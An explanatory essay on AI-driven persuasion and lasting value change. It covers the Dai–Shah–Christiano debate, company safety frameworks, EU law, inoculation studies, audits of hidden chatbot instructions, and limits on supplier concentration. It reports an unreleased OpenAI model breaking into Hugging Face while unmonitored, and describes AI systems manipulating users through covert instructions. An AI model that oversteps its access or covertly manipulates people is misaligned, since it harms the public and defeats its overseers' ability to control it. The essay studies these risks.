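The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg's team partly support Dai's argument, because participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. But attackers can't measure lasting success as easily as he suggested. Most of the effect faded within months, so a government that chose its messages by their immediate effect might choose ones that don't last. Frightened citizens may also fake approval. The asymmetry Dai describes is clearest when an attacker needs only a quick change in behaviour, such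 as a vote next week.

### What other researchers replied

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick moral reactions to be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but he thought that their ability to reason explicitly and notice the limits of their knowledge should help them detect a misleading argument. He added that human reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those our ancestors lived in, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it was trained on.

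Dai replied that reasoning can be wrong for a long time before it reaches the right answer, and that perhaps only a few people would ever get there. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both may be biased the same way when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as examples of people successfully exploiting these weaknesses in others. Shah agreed, on balance, that some arguments are probably both wrong and extremely persuasive. He thought researchers who improve safety step by step as AI advances could leave this problem until later.

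Explicit reasoning may be a weak defence against AI that persuades mainly by supplying factual claims, because a person who reasons perfectly from false claims can still reach a false conclusion.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, accepted that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. But he questioned how much the analogy between people and software added, because the possible remedies for each differ so much. He also thought his own time was better spent making AI try to do what its users want. In a related discussion, he suggested studying which pressures corrupt values, building AI that helps people work out what they want, and changing the default settings of technologies that could manipulate them.

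The analogy made the problem seem larger to Dai. He had thought of human failures as occasional bugs in unusual cases, but now thought people might behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly in the situations around it.

Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong by her own standard. If her values determine what is right and wrong for her, there seems to be nothing to compare them with. Dai had no complete answer, but he thought some values were more arbitrary than others. In his view, a value someone acquired because a cosmic ray struck her brain has less claim on her than one she learned as a child or can defend with good reasons. He also suggested that people's values apply to their mental picture of the world, and that this picture may break down in a strange enough situation.

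The objection is easier to answer for a government campaign than for a computer game full of conscious creatures. A citizen who turned against journalists because of invented stories can later learn that the stories were false, and may then reject her new view by her own standards. If she would keep that view even after learning everything about how she came to hold it, calling the change a malfunction requires one of the contested philosophical tests of wrongful change.

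### The general case and its critics

There is also a broader case for calling this a safety problem, without the analogy with machine learning. A change in values can lead millions of people to support a war or give up their means of removing a government. They may not notice the change, because they judge their new values by those same values. If it has also damaged their judgement, they have lost what they would need to correct it.

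Carbon monoxide is dangerous for similar reasons. People can't smell it, and it confuses them, so they may not realise that they should leave the house. They need an alarm before there is a leak. Someone who thinks of value change this way will not wait for the public to complain before protecting independent newspapers and the freedom to question officials.

But citizens disagree about which changes in values are harmful, whereas everyone agrees on what a carbon monoxide alarm should detect. Critics can argue that the problem is a matter of rights and politics, which voters, courts and legislatures should settle openly. Calling it a safety problem makes it sound like a technical question for experts, and could give officials a reason to police opinion. Suppose a safety agency treats falling support for a free press as evidence of manipulation and orders AI companies to reverse it. Its next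 director could do the same when support for the ruling party falls. China already requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

This objection is much stronger against rules about what people should value than against rules about how anyone may influence them. A law against secretly instructing a chatbot to favour the government, or a rule that lets outsiders inspect the chatbot's instructions, doesn't require anyone to decide whether citizens should like the government. But rules about methods still need a definition of manipulation, and a government could enforce them only against its opponents.

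Rights and safety can also support each other. Free speech and a free press are political rights that let people find and correct mistakes. The safety argument adds a reason to protect these rights before anyone can prove harm.

### What AI companies have decided

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. An early version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion on the grounds that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of its risks need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who saw this as a shift away from treating persuasion as a core risk.

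The framework closely tracks only abilities that meet five criteria. A lasting change in a population's values would meet some of them better than others.

| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Would a lasting change in values meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Yes, though the path may be long |
| Measurable | Tests that track the potential for harm | So far only for short-term persuasion |
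| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if it led to something like a war |
| Net new | An outcome that was impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Partly, since schools and radio have done it at greater cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or can't feasibly undo | Possibly, if people lose the ability to correct it |

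A country whose people had peacefully stopped caring whether they could remove their rulers might have no extra deaths and a growing economy, in which case it would not have suffered severe harm as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI's decision therefore reflects its definition and doesn't show that such a change would be harmless.

OpenAI still restricts manipulation through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening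 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the earlier promises didn't change.

OpenAI may yet reconsider how it treats persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, although the reasons it gave concerned hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a new model.

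Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause additional severe harm on a large scale. Before releasing such a model publicly, Google must make a documented case that its safeguards are good enough. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

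Google recommends only moderate security against theft for such a model, the same level it recommends for models that could help with serious cyberattacks. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This is reasonable for a free country facing a foreign propaganda campaign, because journalists can expose it, but much less reasonable where the manipulator also controls the journalists.

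Both companies designed their frameworks mainly to stop outsiders from misusing their models. Google also considers insiders, but thinks background checks and access limits are enough for now. Those measures might stop a rogue employee, but they wouldn't stop an owner who decided to shape public opinion, or a government that ordered the company to do so.

Anthropic has been more cautious about making persuasion a formal test. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. The constitution it published in 2026 for its chatbot, Claude, is more direct. Claude is supposed to avoid manipulating people and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

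### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that tricked pensioners into giving away their savings would be a clear case. One that slowly made its users care less about a free press would be much harder to prosecute, because the harm wouldn't be visible in any single decision. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

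The accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing the concern about values. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that companies must assess in their most advanced models. This risk covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, including among large populations. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in 2025. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a type of risk in Europe that it no longer tracks in its own framework.

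### Training people to recognise manipulation

Teaching people how manipulation works can protect them without anyone deciding what they should believe. Psychologists call this inoculation because it involves warning people about a misleading technique and showing them a weak example before they meet a real one. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 people to find out how long the protection lasts.

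In one experiment, people estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those who then read a misleading petition lowered their average estimate from 84% to 80%. Those who first read a warning about such claims raised theirs from 85% to 92%, despite reading the same petition. Other experiments used a short video about emotional language or a game in which players spread invented misinformation.

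The table gives the size of the protection in standard deviations. Some participants also had a booster after eight or nine days.

| Method | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The best booster for the video reminded people how to spot emotional language. A booster that only stressed the threat of misinformation helped only slightly more than no booster. People's memory of the lesson predicted their resistance better than their motivation did. The text booster may not have helped, because the difference between one reading and two was small enough to be due to chance.

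These results suggest that short lessons can help for about a month and that people need reminders, but they don't show that such lessons protect values. The participants judged factual claims or social media posts, and none spent years with a chatbot that subtly favoured one side. Recognising emotional language also wouldn't help much against AI that persuades people with a long list of calm, false claims.

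The lessons could also serve a ruler. A government could teach citizens that foreign journalists use emotional language to mislead them, and citizens might then dismiss a true report of a massacre because it was upsetting. Few organisations can reach a whole population with such lessons, and some of those that can could also manipulate that population. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped run the research, and more than 5 million Americans have seen the videos as advertisements on Google's YouTube.

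### Disclosure and outside audits

People can judge a chatbot's advice better if they know whose instructions it follows. OpenAI has promised to publish the important rules behind ChatGPT's behaviour and to tell users about significant changes to them, including changes that local laws require. It has also committed never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective.

These promises cover OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. The Model Spec also says that adapting a product to a particular country shouldn't override the spec's stronger rules, except where the law requires it. A ruler who controls the legislature could use that exception.

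A promise is also hard to check from outside. The audits of chatbots on propaganda show that researchers can compare models' answers to thousands of questions without a company's help. But they have to know roughly what to ask, and they could easily miss a hidden instruction that applies only to certain users or only in the week before an election. Auditors who could read the instructions and the records of changes would have a much better chance of finding it.

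Companies can test for manipulation themselves. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. Its researchers record participants' views, then randomly assign each person to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or a comparison group with no AI. Afterwards, they measure how participants' views and behaviour have changed. This design could catch a model that manipulates people without being told to. Such experiments are short, though, so they reveal little about effects that build up over years.

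Companies also have reason to be lenient with themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, praises several improvements but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Even an honest company can misjudge its models. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

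### AI that refuses to help

Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse orders, like the soldiers and officials it might replace. If the AI systems that wrote a government's propaganda and ran its surveillance refused illegitimate orders, the government would again need many people to cooperate.

But someone has to decide which orders are illegitimate. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The 2026 Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, also warns that a model that privately decides what society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A company that could train its AI to refuse one party's requests as illegitimate would itself hold a great deal of power.

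A narrow list of refusals reduces this danger, because refusing to run thousands of fake accounts or to help cancel an election requires less political judgement than refusing to write a speech for the detention law. But even narrow refusals work only if the model recognises what it is helping with. A request for one news headline looks harmless, even when it comes from someone mass-producing false stories, like the Claude user in Bangladesh. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

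Refusals don't stop anyone who can use a different model, and people can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. A national government could also train its own model without refusals. Google likewise expects its own safeguards to protect society only if other developers adopt comparable ones.

### Limiting any one supplier's reach

A rule that keeps any one company or government office from supplying most of a country's AI would limit the damage if the other safeguards failed. It also wouldn't require anyone to judge which opinions are healthy. The best evidence for such a rule comes from older media. In Russia's 1999 election, for example, an independent television channel took votes from the government's party. No comparable study has tested whether people who use several chatbots are harder to manipulate.

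OpenAI relies on competition in a similar way. It gives companies that build on its models wide freedom, trusting that those that restrict users too heavily will lose customers in an open market. But customers can leave only if they know about the restrictions and have an alternative. Where a government licenses every chatbot, they may lack both the knowledge and the alternative.

Having many suppliers helps less if their models were all trained on the same state media, because a user who asked three chatbots about her government could get the same slant from all three. She would be better protected if the chatbots also drew on independent reporting.

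Competition has risks too. Dai worried about a world of many AI systems, each working for its owner and trying to change everyone else's values. Breaking up one dominant supplier could leave people facing several manipulators. People would at least hear them contradict one another, and each company would have a reason to expose its rivals' manipulation.
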